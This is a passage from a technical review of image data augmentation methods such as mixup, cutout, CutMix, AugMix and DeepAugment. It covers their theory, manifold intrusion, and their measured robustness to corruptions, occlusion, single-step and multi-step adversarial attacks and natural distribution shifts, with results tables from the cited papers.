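where $c_x$ reflects the length of the inputs and $R$ is the smallest absolute cosine between the weight vector and any training input. The proof assumes that the model already classifies the training examples correctly. One input almost at right angles to the weights is enough to shrink the guaranteed radius to nearly nothing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the result to certain neural networks, but claim protection only against small attacks, which tend to be those that an attacker computes in a single step.

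The same reasoning applies much less well to large shifts, because the slope at a training image predicts the output only after a small step, and thick fog or an unfamiliar camera can move an image a long way. The penalty also covers only the directions $r-x_i$, from one training image to another. If a new sensor adds a fine grain that clean photographs hardly ever contain, mixup barely trains the network to ignore it.

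### What hiding and replacing regions teaches

Cutout is usually explained as a way to make a network use more of an object's features. A network that recognises cats mainly by their faces gets a high loss when the blank square covers the face, because the label is still "cat". It can lower that loss by also learning the tail, fur and paws. CutMix has a similar effect, since any part of the cat may be the only part left in the composite.

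Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, prove a related result for simplified images. Each image has at least eight patches. One patch contains a feature that indicates the class, another contains strong noise unrelated to the class, and the rest contain weaker noise. Features are common, rare or extremely rare. In pictures of cats, for example, faces might be common and tails rare. The network has two trainable neurons, one for each class, and sums their responses over all patches.

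With ordinary training, this network learns the common features. When an image has a rare feature, the network memorises the strong noise patch, which is enough to classify that training image correctly but doesn't help with new ones. Cutout sometimes blanks out the noise patch, so memorising it is no longer enough, and the network also learns the rare features, but not the extremely rare ones. With CutMix, the network learns all the features, and its test accuracy is almost perfect.

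CutMix does best because of how it mixes labels. The mixed label depends on how many patches come from each image, regardless of what the patches show. To match this label, the network has to shift its output by roughly the same amount for every patch swapped, so no single patch can decide the class. Oh and Yun prove that at the minimum of the CutMix loss, the network responds almost uniformly across all patches.

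The proof does not quite establish the intuitive explanation. Each simplified image has only one informative patch, so cutout can't teach the network to use the tail when the face is hidden, and it helps by hiding noise instead. A network that responds evenly to every patch also responds to the noise patches. This is harmless in the simplified data, where noise is unrelated to the label. In photographs, however, the background often correlates with the label, so such a network would presumably learn the background too.

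Oh and Yun also test on data from the training distribution. Their result could still apply to a shift that makes rare features common, such as a new set of photos in which most of the cats face away from the camera. A network that never learned to recognise tails would lose far more accuracy on those photos than on the original test set.

### When a blend lands on another class

A blended image can coincide with a real example of a different class, which researchers call manifold intrusion. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, show this with three points on a line. The points at −1 and +1 belong to class 1, and the point at 0 belongs to class 2. An even blend of the outer points is labelled class 1 but coincides with the class 2 point. Sohn and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to these points and computed its margin, a measure of how clearly it separates the classes. The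 margin was 7/16 with ordinary mixup and 1/2, the maximum, when they blended only points of different classes.

Intrusion can also make a classifier mislabel its own training data. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, use the same arrangement, with the points at 0, 1 and 2. They prove that for a large enough $\alpha$, a continuous classifier that closely approximates mixup's optimum misclassifies a training point. They also train a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on the three points. The network should give the middle point a class-1 probability near 0, but it gives 0.156 with $\alpha=1$, 0.603 with $\alpha=32$ and 0.650 with $\alpha=128$, so it misclassifies the point at the two stronger settings.

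When $\alpha$ is very large, mixup blends every pair of points evenly. Three points can be paired in nine ways if order counts and a point can be paired with itself. Two of these pairings average the outer points, which puts a class-1 label on the middle point, and one pairs the middle point with itself, which gives it a class-2 label. The best prediction at that point is therefore two thirds for class 1, close to the 0.650 that the network learned.

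Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that mixup's optimum would classify the training points correctly on any finite dataset if classifiers were allowed to be discontinuous. Neural networks are continuous functions, so a guarantee for them requires that no training example lies on a line through an example of another class and any third example. Under that condition, mixup's optimum fits the original training data and is continuous at every training example.

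Photographs seem to satisfy the condition well enough, because they have thousands of pixels and the average of two very rarely matches a third. Chidambaram and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\alpha=1024$, which makes nearly every blend an even average. Accuracy on the original training images still came within 1% of ordinary training.

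With only a few input features, blends have much less room to avoid other classes. Sohn and colleagues list ten small datasets on which mixup is less accurate than ordinary training. Mixup lowered accuracy by about 34 percentage points on a two-circle dataset of their own and by about 12 on one of the real datasets. They also identify another cause, proving that for one kind of simple classifier, labels proportional to the mixing weight reduce the margin even when no blend lands on another class. To fix these problems, they estimate how the examples of each class are distributed and relabel every blend according to the class it most resembles.

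### When CutMix labels an object that is not there

CutMix rarely produces a composite that could pass for a real picture of a third class. Its false labels arise because it weights classes by area instead of content, and the worst of them give weight to a class with no visible object. On ImageNet, Nauen and colleagues found that the pasted rectangle contains only background in 13.3% of composites, yet its class gets an average weight of 15.3%. In another 3.7%, the rectangle covers the whole object in the base image, yet that object's class keeps an average weight of 45.4%. Multiplying frequency by average weight shows that the second error accounts for nearly half of the label weight misplaced in these two ways, even though it is much less common.

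For the smallest tenth of objects, 40% of composites have one of these two errors. CutMix also tends to give the pasted image more label weight than the visible part of its object warrants.

Suppose CutMix pastes a piece of lawn from a dog photograph onto a picture of a boat, with a label that is 15% dog. The network can match this label only by associating the lawn with dogs. If dogs in the training set often appear on grass, the network learns a connection that may not hold outside that set. Nauen and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test images and did not test whether their corrected labels reduce reliance on backgrounds. CutMix also tolerates considerable label error, as the even split in the CIFAR-100 ablation showed.

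### Why very long mixup training can hurt

A network may ignore a few false labels early in training and fit them later. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without cropping or flipping. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, although the training loss was still improving. Ordinary training showed no such decline. ResNet-34 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100. When they added crops and flips, the decline began much later, and they had to train for up to 7,000 epochs on a tenth of the data to see it.

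A network can in principle fit the mixup labels completely, but its loss will not reach zero, because even a perfect prediction of a blended label has a positive cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues prove that, for uniform mixing weights and $C$ balanced classes, the loss can't fall below $(C-1)/(2C)$, or 0.45 for ten classes. A network whose loss is near this minimum has fitted the mixup labels, including the wrong ones.

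To explain the decline, Liu and colleagues analyse a simpler regression problem in which gradient descent has an exact solution. Let $\theta_t$ now stand for a parameter of the model at time $t$, $\theta^*$ for its value under correct labels and $\theta^{\text{noise}}$ for the offset caused by label errors. Along any one direction in which the model learns at a rate $k$, the solution is

$$\theta_t-\theta^*=(\theta_0-\theta^*)\,e^{-kt}+(1-e^{-kt})\,\theta^{\text{noise}}.$$

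The first term is the distance left over from the starting point, and it shrinks during training. The second starts at zero and grows. Test error can therefore fall while the first term dominates and rise once the second does.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete for image classification. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the regression setting may not explain classification perfectly. They also count a mixup label as wrong when it disagrees with the true class of the blended image, but an overlay of a dog and a cat may not have a true class. The evidence for the decline doesn't depend on this explanation.

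The danger is greatest with a small dataset, little other augmentation and a very long run. In the ImageNet experiments of the previous section, mixup did better with 200 epochs than with 90. ImageNet has over 20 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and its usual recipes add crops and other changes, so a network is probably still far from fitting every blend after 200 or 300 epochs.

### Affinity and diversity

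The explanations so far are specific to one or two methods. Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, looked for something that would predict the value of any augmentation. They propose two measurements. Affinity compares the accuracy $A$ of a network $m$, trained on clean images, on augmented and on clean validation images:

$$\text{affinity}=\frac{A(m,D'_{\text{val}})}{A(m,D_{\text{val}})}.$$

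An affinity of 1 means that a network trained without the augmentation is as accurate on augmented images as on unaugmented ones. Diversity is the final training loss with the augmentation divided by the final training loss without it, so it is high when the augmented images are hard to fit.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and more than 220 on ImageNet. Neither measure predicted accuracy on its own. On CIFAR-10, a 16-pixel cutout square had an affinity below 0.83, a fairly drastic change, yet it raised test accuracy by more than two points. Among augmentations of similar diversity, those with higher affinity did better, and among those of similar affinity, higher diversity helped. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 images rotated by 60 degrees, an intermediate share worked best, with intermediate affinity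 and diversity.

To measure the pattern, they compared augmentations in pairs and checked whether the one that gave higher accuracy also had higher affinity or higher diversity. It did in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a pair passes if the more accurate augmentation is higher on either measure. If both measures were unrelated to accuracy and to each other, 75% of pairs would pass by chance. If diversity always rose as affinity fell, every pair would pass, whatever the accuracies. *DivAug* (2021) reports that the two measures do conflict to some extent and suggests that a balance between them may work best. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024), later studies also found that augmentation helps most when both are high.

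The account is also limited in practice because measuring diversity requires training a network with the augmentation, and one could then just test that network. However, the loss after ten epochs is already a good guide. Part of mixup's diversity comes from its blended labels, which by themselves are enough to keep the training loss well above zero.

Affinity can be misleading under distribution shift. It measures closeness to the clean data, but the corruption experiments of Mintun and colleagues in the first section showed that closeness to the new data matters. Heavy blur has low affinity because a network trained on clean images does badly on blurred ones. If the network will be used on blurred images, that is when training on blur would be most useful. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested accuracy only on ordinary images, so their results don't settle whether the two measurements predict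 accuracy on shifted ones.

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) also report a finding that is consistent with the decline under long mixup training. In an earlier version of *Affinity and Diversity*, they switched each augmentation off partway through training and finished on clean images. Test accuracy often jumped soon afterwards, and some augmentations that had been harmful when used throughout became helpful. Finishing on clean images gives the network a chance to unlearn anything false it learned from the augmented ones.

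### Flat minima

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer an account that does address shifts. Training adjusts a network's weights until the loss reaches a low point, or minimum. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. A small change to an image can have the same effect on the output as a small change to the weights. From this, Yoo and Yoon argue that if a network's loss stays low when each training image changes slightly, it also stays low when the weights change slightly, so the minimum is flat.

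Their main assumption is that the augmentation can produce every image within some distance $\gamma_{\mathcal{A}}$ of the original. Under this assumption, they prove that the sharpest perfect solution on the augmented data is no sharper than the sharpest one on the clean data. They then bound the error on a new distribution $\mathcal{T}$ by the sum of the training error on augmented data, half the divergence between $\mathcal{T}$ and the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a complexity term that shrinks as $\gamma_{\mathcal{A}}$ grows.

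The bound gives little assurance for large shifts. Half the divergence is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ assign to the same set of images. It approaches 1 when the old and new images are easy to tell apart, as clean and very noisy photographs are. The bound then rules out nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Augmenting the training images does not reduce the divergence.

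The theory also doesn't fit mixup, CutMix or cutout. Yoo and Yoon exclude augmentations that change labels, such as mixup, and CutMix changes them too. Cutout keeps the label, but it can produce only one image for each position of the square, so its images don't fill the space around the original.

Yoo and Yoon tested their account on five other augmentations: AugMix; PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the original; RandAugment, which applies standard edits; and DeepAug and StyleAug, which use image-to-image networks to change the picture's appearance. The account predicts that methods that produce more samples near the original will find flatter minima and be more robust. The table gives the share of augmented CIFAR-100 images within a distance of 0.5 of the original, the sharpness of the minimum by one of three measures, the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, and the accuracy on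 PACS, a benchmark whose test pictures differ in artistic style from its training pictures.

| | Samples near the original (%) | Sharpness (lower is flatter) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | PACS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 2.37 | 59.1 | 79.8 |
| AugMix | 9.9 | 1.87 | 42.6 | 82.1 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 1.67 | 46.6 | 83.4 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 1.40 | 35.1 | 79.5 |
| DeepAug | 0.01 | 2.38 | 62.3 | 64.4 |
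| StyleAug | 0.00 | 3.39 | 70.9 | 83.7 |

The three methods with a noticeable share of nearby samples find flatter minima and do better on corrupted images than ordinary training, as the account predicts. Otherwise, the number of nearby samples is a poor predictor of performance on corrupted images. PixMix does clearly better on them than AugMix, with about one-eightieth as many nearby samples.

Sharpness follows the corruption results more closely, with only AugMix and RandAugment out of order. But this depends on which of the three sharpness measures is used. By another measure, DeepAug reaches by far the flattest minimum on CIFAR-100, although it does worse than ordinary training on the corrupted images. Liu and colleagues add some indirect support from outside the theory's scope. They found that when mixup training went on too long, the network moved into sharper minima while its test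 accuracy fell.

The PACS results fit least well. StyleAug has no samples near the original and the sharpest minimum on CIFAR-100, yet it is the most accurate method on PACS. A simpler explanation is that StyleAug varies the style of the training pictures, and the training and test pictures in PACS differ in style. On OfficeHome, another benchmark with several visual domains, StyleAug reached only 64.5%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary training.

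## Which methods protect against noise, blur, occlusion and small adversarial changes?

Yoo and Yoon's comparison left out mixup, cutout and CutMix, but Hendrycks and colleagues had tested all three alongside AugMix in the paper that introduced it. They trained four convolutional networks with each method on clean CIFAR images, always with the usual crops and flips, then measured error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The table shows the average error over the four networks. AutoAugment applies standard edits that an automated search has tuned for accuracy, and adversarial training uses images that an attack has altered.

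| Error (%) | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 38.3 |

On clean images, all the methods except adversarial training are within half a point of one another, and cutout is the best. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, cutout and CutMix do slightly worse than standard training, while mixup removes about a fifth of the errors and AugMix more than half. Choosing a method by its clean accuracy would therefore have meant picking one of the worst for corrupted images.

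On CIFAR-10-C, mixup did better than standard training on all four networks, and CutMix did worse. Part of mixup's advantage could come from weight decay, because Hendrycks and colleagues followed earlier work on mixup and used a weaker setting for it (0.0001) than for everything else (0.0005). Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, found a similar order with a larger network on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The network's error was 45.1% with standard training, 42.8% with mixup, 49.8% with CutMix and 51.7% with cutout.

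Cutout and CutMix probably fail against noise and blur because they leave the visible pixels sharp, whereas mixup changes nearly every pixel. A network trained with cutout can therefore keep relying on fine detail, which noise and blur destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues examined this reliance by adding regular wave patterns to the test images, one pattern at a time. Coarse patterns did little harm, but some fine ones raised the error of a standard network above 80%, and a network trained with cutout had much the same weakness. In the experiments of Chun and colleagues, cutout raised the error on noisy CIFAR-100 images from 74.6% to 89.8%.

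Predictions can also be unstable when the damage is slight. Hendrycks and colleagues made short videos in which an image gradually changes, for example by getting brighter, and counted how often the predicted class switched between neighbouring frames. It switched 4.3% of the time with standard training, 3.6% with mixup, 4.9% with cutout, 5.2% with CutMix and 1.6% with AugMix.

### How AugMix works

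AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image, so the label never needs to change. For each training image $x$, it does the following:

1. Make three copies and put each through its own chain of one to three random edits, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.
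4. Repeat these steps to get a second altered image.
5. Pass the original and both altered images through the network, and penalise it for giving them different predictions.

The altered image is

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

A long chain of edits produces a lot of variety but can make an image unrecognisable. AugMix limits this by keeping the chains short and blending the original back in.

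The penalty is a consistency loss. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the network's predicted probabilities for the original and the two altered images, and let $\bar{p}$ be their average. The full loss is

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\frac{\beta}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\text{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar{p}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If all three predictions agree, the penalty is zero. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and on one altered image but 0.3 on the other, with "cat" as the only alternative. The average is then 0.7 and the penalty is about 0.19 times $\beta$. The label $y$ enters only through the original image. The altered images just have to produce the same prediction.

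Hendrycks and colleagues tested the components separately on a Wide ResNet, one of the four networks:

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 |
| One random chain of edits per image | 17.0 |
| One random chain and the consistency loss | 14.7 |
| Mixed chains | 13.1 |
| Mixed chains and the consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 |
| AugMix applied on top of mixup | 13.3 |

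Random edits alone account for almost two thirds of the improvement. AutoAugment, whose edits were chosen for accuracy on clean images, reached only 23.9% on the same network, so variety mattered more here than tuning. Adding mixup made AugMix worse, possibly because the extra blending makes manifold intrusion more likely, where a blend looks like a real image of another class.

### Corrupted ImageNet photographs

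On ImageNet-C, the usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE), measured relative to AlexNet's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4 with AugMix, while its error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. The corruption error fell for every type of corruption, most of all for contrast (by 21 points) and motion blur (by 18). Adding Stylized ImageNet, which repaints the training photographs in other artistic styles, lowered the mCE to 64.9 but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

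That comparison left out mixup, cutout and CutMix. Chun and colleagues included all three, along with label smoothing, and also tested the same networks on partly covered and adversarially altered images.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean error (%) | mCE | Error with centre covered (%) | Error under a single-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 23.7 | 77.6 | 46.0 | 91.9 |
| Label smoothing | 22.3 | 74.4 | 44.4 | 73.6 |
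| Cutout | 22.9 | 78.0 | 29.7 | 88.5 |
| Mixup | 22.6 | 71.9 | 44.2 | 75.6 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 22.4 | 69.1 | 42.3 | 69.4 |
| CutMix | 21.6 | 78.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |

CutMix has the lowest clean error and the highest mCE. The standard networks in the two papers differ by about three points of mCE, so improvements are easier to compare than final scores. Mixup lowered the mCE by 5.7 points and AugMix by 12.2. Mixup's improvement was fairly even, at 5 to 6 points in each of the four families of corruption. CutMix slightly reduced error on blur and weather corruptions but increased it on noise and digital ones.

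Label smoothing doesn't alter the photographs, yet it lowered the mCE by 3.1 points, so some of mixup's protection on ImageNet-C may come from its softer labels. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, label smoothing alone raised the error from 45.1% to 46.5%, so softer labels don't reliably protect against corruption.

What fills the square also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a relative of cutout that fills random regions with uniform noise instead of a blank, and tuned it over 30 settings. It lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 74.3. It helped most with corruptions that resemble the filling. The errors for the three kinds of noise each fell by 12 points, but the error for motion blur fell by only 3.

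### Do the gains extend to different corruptions?

As the first section showed, augmentations help most with corruptions that resemble them. To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues start with a network trained on ordinary images and use the numbers in its last hidden layer, $\hat{f}(x)$, as a description of an image. The description of an edit or corruption $t$ is the average change it causes over a sample of images:

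$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{f}(t(x))-\hat{f}(x)\big].$$

They then draw 100,000 random edits $a$ from an augmentation method and find the one closest to the average sample $c$ of a corruption:

$$d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Mintun and colleagues use the minimum distance between augmentation and corruption, which ignores how often the augmentation produces anything like the corruption. To justify this choice, they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise. They expect this because a network can often memorise rare examples, so a few close matches are enough. The average distance, by contrast, grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell.

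The measure also finds some less obvious matches. Solarising, one of AugMix's edits, inserts bright pixels and is close to impulse noise. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square region, is close to the frosted-glass blur, probably because the glass effect shuffles nearby pixels. For brightness, however, the measured distance hardly predicts error.

To test whether robustness extends beyond the corruptions in ImageNet-C, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new ones, including warps, colour distortions and scattered sparkles. They kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C and adjusted the severities so that a standard network would make about as many errors on one set as on the other. The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50. DeepAugment is the method called DeepAug in the previous section.

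| | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on the new corruptions (%) | Improvement on ImageNet-C (points) | Improvement on the new corruptions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over standard training, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise and several similar corruptions, which favours a method built around that noise. On CIFAR-10, AugMix's error rose from 11.1% on the old corruptions to 16.0% on the new ones, still far below the 27% error of standard training.

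The new corruptions are not simply harder than the original ones. Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong networks that rely mainly on things other than augmentation, such as a better design or more data. These networks did not consistently do worse on the new set, and three had lower errors.

Even so, the remaining improvement depends heavily on which corruptions are in the test. AugMix cut the error on one kind of dark, speckled noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but barely changed the error on sparkles. Without the speckled noise and a checkerboard pattern, AugMix's error is 54.3%, compared with 57.4% for the standard network. Mintun and colleagues suggest tuning a method on one group of corruptions and using a dissimilar group for the final test.

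Their results support using a broad collection of edits. A new corruption is more likely to resemble at least one edit in a varied collection, and adding irrelevant edits usually does little harm as long as a relevant one is present. They did not test mixup, cutout or CutMix on the new corruptions, and they note that mixup's effect is harder to relate to the images alone because it also blends labels. Whether mixup's moderate improvement extends to dissimilar corruptions is therefore still unknown.

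### Networks trained on web images

Li and colleagues had more evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for web-trained models, beyond the image search described in the first section. They computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of the features a network extracts from two sets of images. The distance from the web collection LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C. Strong models also scored similarly to one another on ImageNet-C but very differently on LAION-C.

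Both observations fit that view, but a model could also score well on ImageNet-C because it generalises well, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations. A web-trained model's ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence that the augmentation its developers used helped.

Models can score poorly on LAION-C even when the objects are still recognisable. Li and colleagues continued training one large model on images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stray patches, while its accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 points. As with ImageNet-C, training on the exact distortion raises accuracy but removes the shift that the test was meant to measure.

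The study also tested 19 people under laboratory conditions, in 11,400 trials. The best models matched the best people on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the others, including the stray patches. The models and the people often made mistakes on different images, so the models' success doesn't imply that they recognise objects the way people do.

### Partly hidden objects

Cutout and CutMix do much better when something covers part of the object. Yun and colleagues blanked out either the centre of each ImageNet test image or everything except the centre, and varied the size of the blank region. Cutout and CutMix greatly reduced the error in both tests, while mixup helped only slightly. CutMix came close to cutout even though its training images contain no blank regions.

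Chun and colleagues covered the centre of each image with a black square half as wide as the image. The standard network's error rose to 46.0%, compared with 29.7% for cutout and 30.1% for CutMix. The differences were larger on CIFAR-100, where the error was 72.2% for standard training, 56.8% for mixup, 32.2% for CutMix and 27.0% for cutout.

This test strongly favours cutout. Yun and colleagues trained cutout with squares 112 pixels wide on ImageNet and 16 on CIFAR, exactly the size of those in the test, so it was tested on almost the same alteration it had trained on. CutMix's result is more convincing because its patches contain parts of other photographs.

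Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, raise the more general objection that a patch hides part of the object but also adds straight edges, corners and a block of colour. They imagine a network that recognises cats from the whole body and would cope well with hidden ears. The network may still answer "truck" if a rectangle over the ears has edges that it associates with trucks. The error would come from the patch's appearance, not from an inability to recognise a partly hidden cat.

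To detect this, they counted wrong predictions for each class before and after adding patches, over five training runs. If the extra mistakes keep falling into the same class, the patch probably contains features the network associates with that class. They found this bias on every dataset they tested, but the most biased network varied with the type of patch. With black patches on CIFAR-10, the bias was strongest for CutMix, whereas with patches cut from other images, it was weak for CutMix and strongest for the standard network. Testing with black patches can therefore make CutMix look less robust than it is.

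Their alternative, iOcclusion, compares accuracy $A$ on training and test images when a share $p$ of the pixels is hidden, and divides the gap by the ordinary gap:

$$\text{iOcclusion}_p=\frac{A(D^{p}_{\text{train}})-A(D^{p}_{\text{test}})}{A(D_{\text{train}})-A(D_{\text{test}})}.$$

A robust network should still recognise its training images when they are partly covered, so the gap between training and test accuracy should stay large. A fragile network should do badly on both sets, which closes the gap. On average, the masks cover the most important pixels in half of the batches and the least important in the rest.

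| CIFAR-10, 30% of pixels covered by other images | Accuracy (%) | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.0 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 58.7 | 0.57 |
| CutMix | 76.6 | 1.09 |
| FMix | 78.0 | 1.46 |
| FMix with only three masks | 60.8 | 1.20 |

FMix is a variant of CutMix with irregularly shaped patches. The version with three fixed masks is close to mixup on plain accuracy but close to CutMix and FMix on iOcclusion. The other networks rank in the same order on both measures, so CutMix's advantage over mixup holds whichever measure is used.

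iOcclusion has an awkward property of its own. A network's score rises if its accuracy on covered test images falls while its accuracy on covered training images stays the same, although nobody would call that network more robust. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett acknowledge that no accepted standard exists for checking such a measure. They also recommend testing on the actual objects where these are known, as they might be in a factory or clinic.

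The type of covering object affects results in more realistic tests. *OASIC* (2026) reports that vegetation and rubble cause more errors than smoke or plain grey patches. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) finds that networks cope less well with diffuse coverings, through which parts of the object remain visible, than with solid ones, so a blank square is a mild test. *OASIC* trains a network on images with grey patches, then paints over the covering object in grey at test time, which in effect turns the realistic problem back into the easy one.

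### Small adversarial changes

Yun and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers against one of the simplest adversarial attacks, which uses full knowledge of the network to compute a small change to the image in a single step. Accuracy under this attack was 8.2% with standard training, 11.5% with cutout, 24.4% with mixup and 31.0% with CutMix.

CutMix did not keep its lead on CIFAR-100, where it did worse than using no extra augmentation. Chun and colleagues found an accuracy under attack of 15.8% for standard training, 36.2% for mixup, 11.1% for CutMix and 8.9% for cutout. Mixup improved on standard training on both datasets.

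Label smoothing alone reached 26.4% accuracy on ImageNet under a single-step attack, slightly above mixup, without changing any training image. Softer labels make a network less confident, which may also explain part of the improvement from mixup and CutMix. These gains could also mean that the single-step attack has become less effective without the network becoming much harder to fool. On CIFAR-100, mixup with label smoothing reached 44.2% accuracy under attack, close to the 48.2% of a network trained on attacked images, and its error on unaltered images was 11 points lower. This combination adds little computation, so it would be a remarkable defence if it also worked against stronger attacks.

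Stronger adversarial attacks refine their change to an image over many steps. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, added mixup, cutout and CutMix to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested the networks against several attacks, most with 20 steps. Against their main attack, accuracy was 42.1% without the extra augmentation and 40 to 41% with mixup or CutMix. With cutout, it was 36% when they applied cutout before computing the attacked training images and 28% when they applied it afterwards.

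Against one other attack, however, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 46.3% with mixup and to 48.4% with CutMix when Huang and colleagues mixed the clean images before computing the attacks. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, and each network's lowest accuracy over all the attacks was 40.6% without extra augmentation, 40.9% with mixup and 40.7% with CutMix. These negligible improvements came with a drop in accuracy on clean images from 74.9% to about 63%.

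Huang and colleagues used one small network and always included adversarial training, so their results don't directly measure how well an ordinary mixup or CutMix network would withstand a multi-step attack. The theoretical guarantee for mixup in the previous section is little reassurance, because it covers only small attacks and can shrink to almost nothing. Accuracy under a single-step attack should not count as evidence that a network is secure until someone tests that network against stronger attacks.

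## Do the gains carry over to new places, cameras and styles?

Natural shifts, unlike the programmed corruptions of the previous section, usually change several things at once. Photographs from another country may also come from a different year and a different camera. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, assembled four datasets to look at such changes more separately:

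- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen very few renditions.
- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of 20 types of business. The 200,000 training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all from one camera system. Each shifted test set changes one thing: an older camera, an earlier year (2017 or 2018), or France as the country.
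- DeepFashion Remixed has pictures of clothing. The 48,000 training images share the same object size, viewpoint, zoom and degree of occlusion, and each of eight test sets changes one of these.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from the website Flickr, which serve as a check on the simulated blurs of ImageNet-C.

### How DeepAugment works

Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through a damaged neural network. They start with two existing networks that take in a picture and output another one. One compresses images and the other increases their resolution, so each would normally return much the same picture. A longer early version of the paper, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020), gives the procedure:

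1. Load the network and apply random distortions to its weights, such as setting some to zero, reversing their sign or transposing them.
2. Pass a training image through the damaged network and distort the signals between its layers as well.
3. Save the output with the original label.
4. Move on to the next image, with a 5% chance of picking new weight distortions first.

Each of the two networks makes a distorted copy of every photograph, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean photograph. The distortions are much more varied than rotations or colour changes, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues the objects stay recognisable. The method also works with untrained image-to-image networks, so it doesn't depend on what the networks have learned about images.

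### Which augmentations helped on which shift

The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 with each augmentation, followed by two alternatives to augmentation. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random number close to 1, and style transfer repaints photographs in the style of artworks. The last column instead gives mean average precision (mAP) averaged over the eight fashion shifts, where higher is better.

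| | Renditions, error (%) | Real blur, error (%) | Storefronts, old camera, error (%) | Storefronts, France, error (%) | Fashion, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.9 | 58.7 | 28.6 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 56.9 | 29.5 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 56.7 | 31.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 54.4 | 28.0 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
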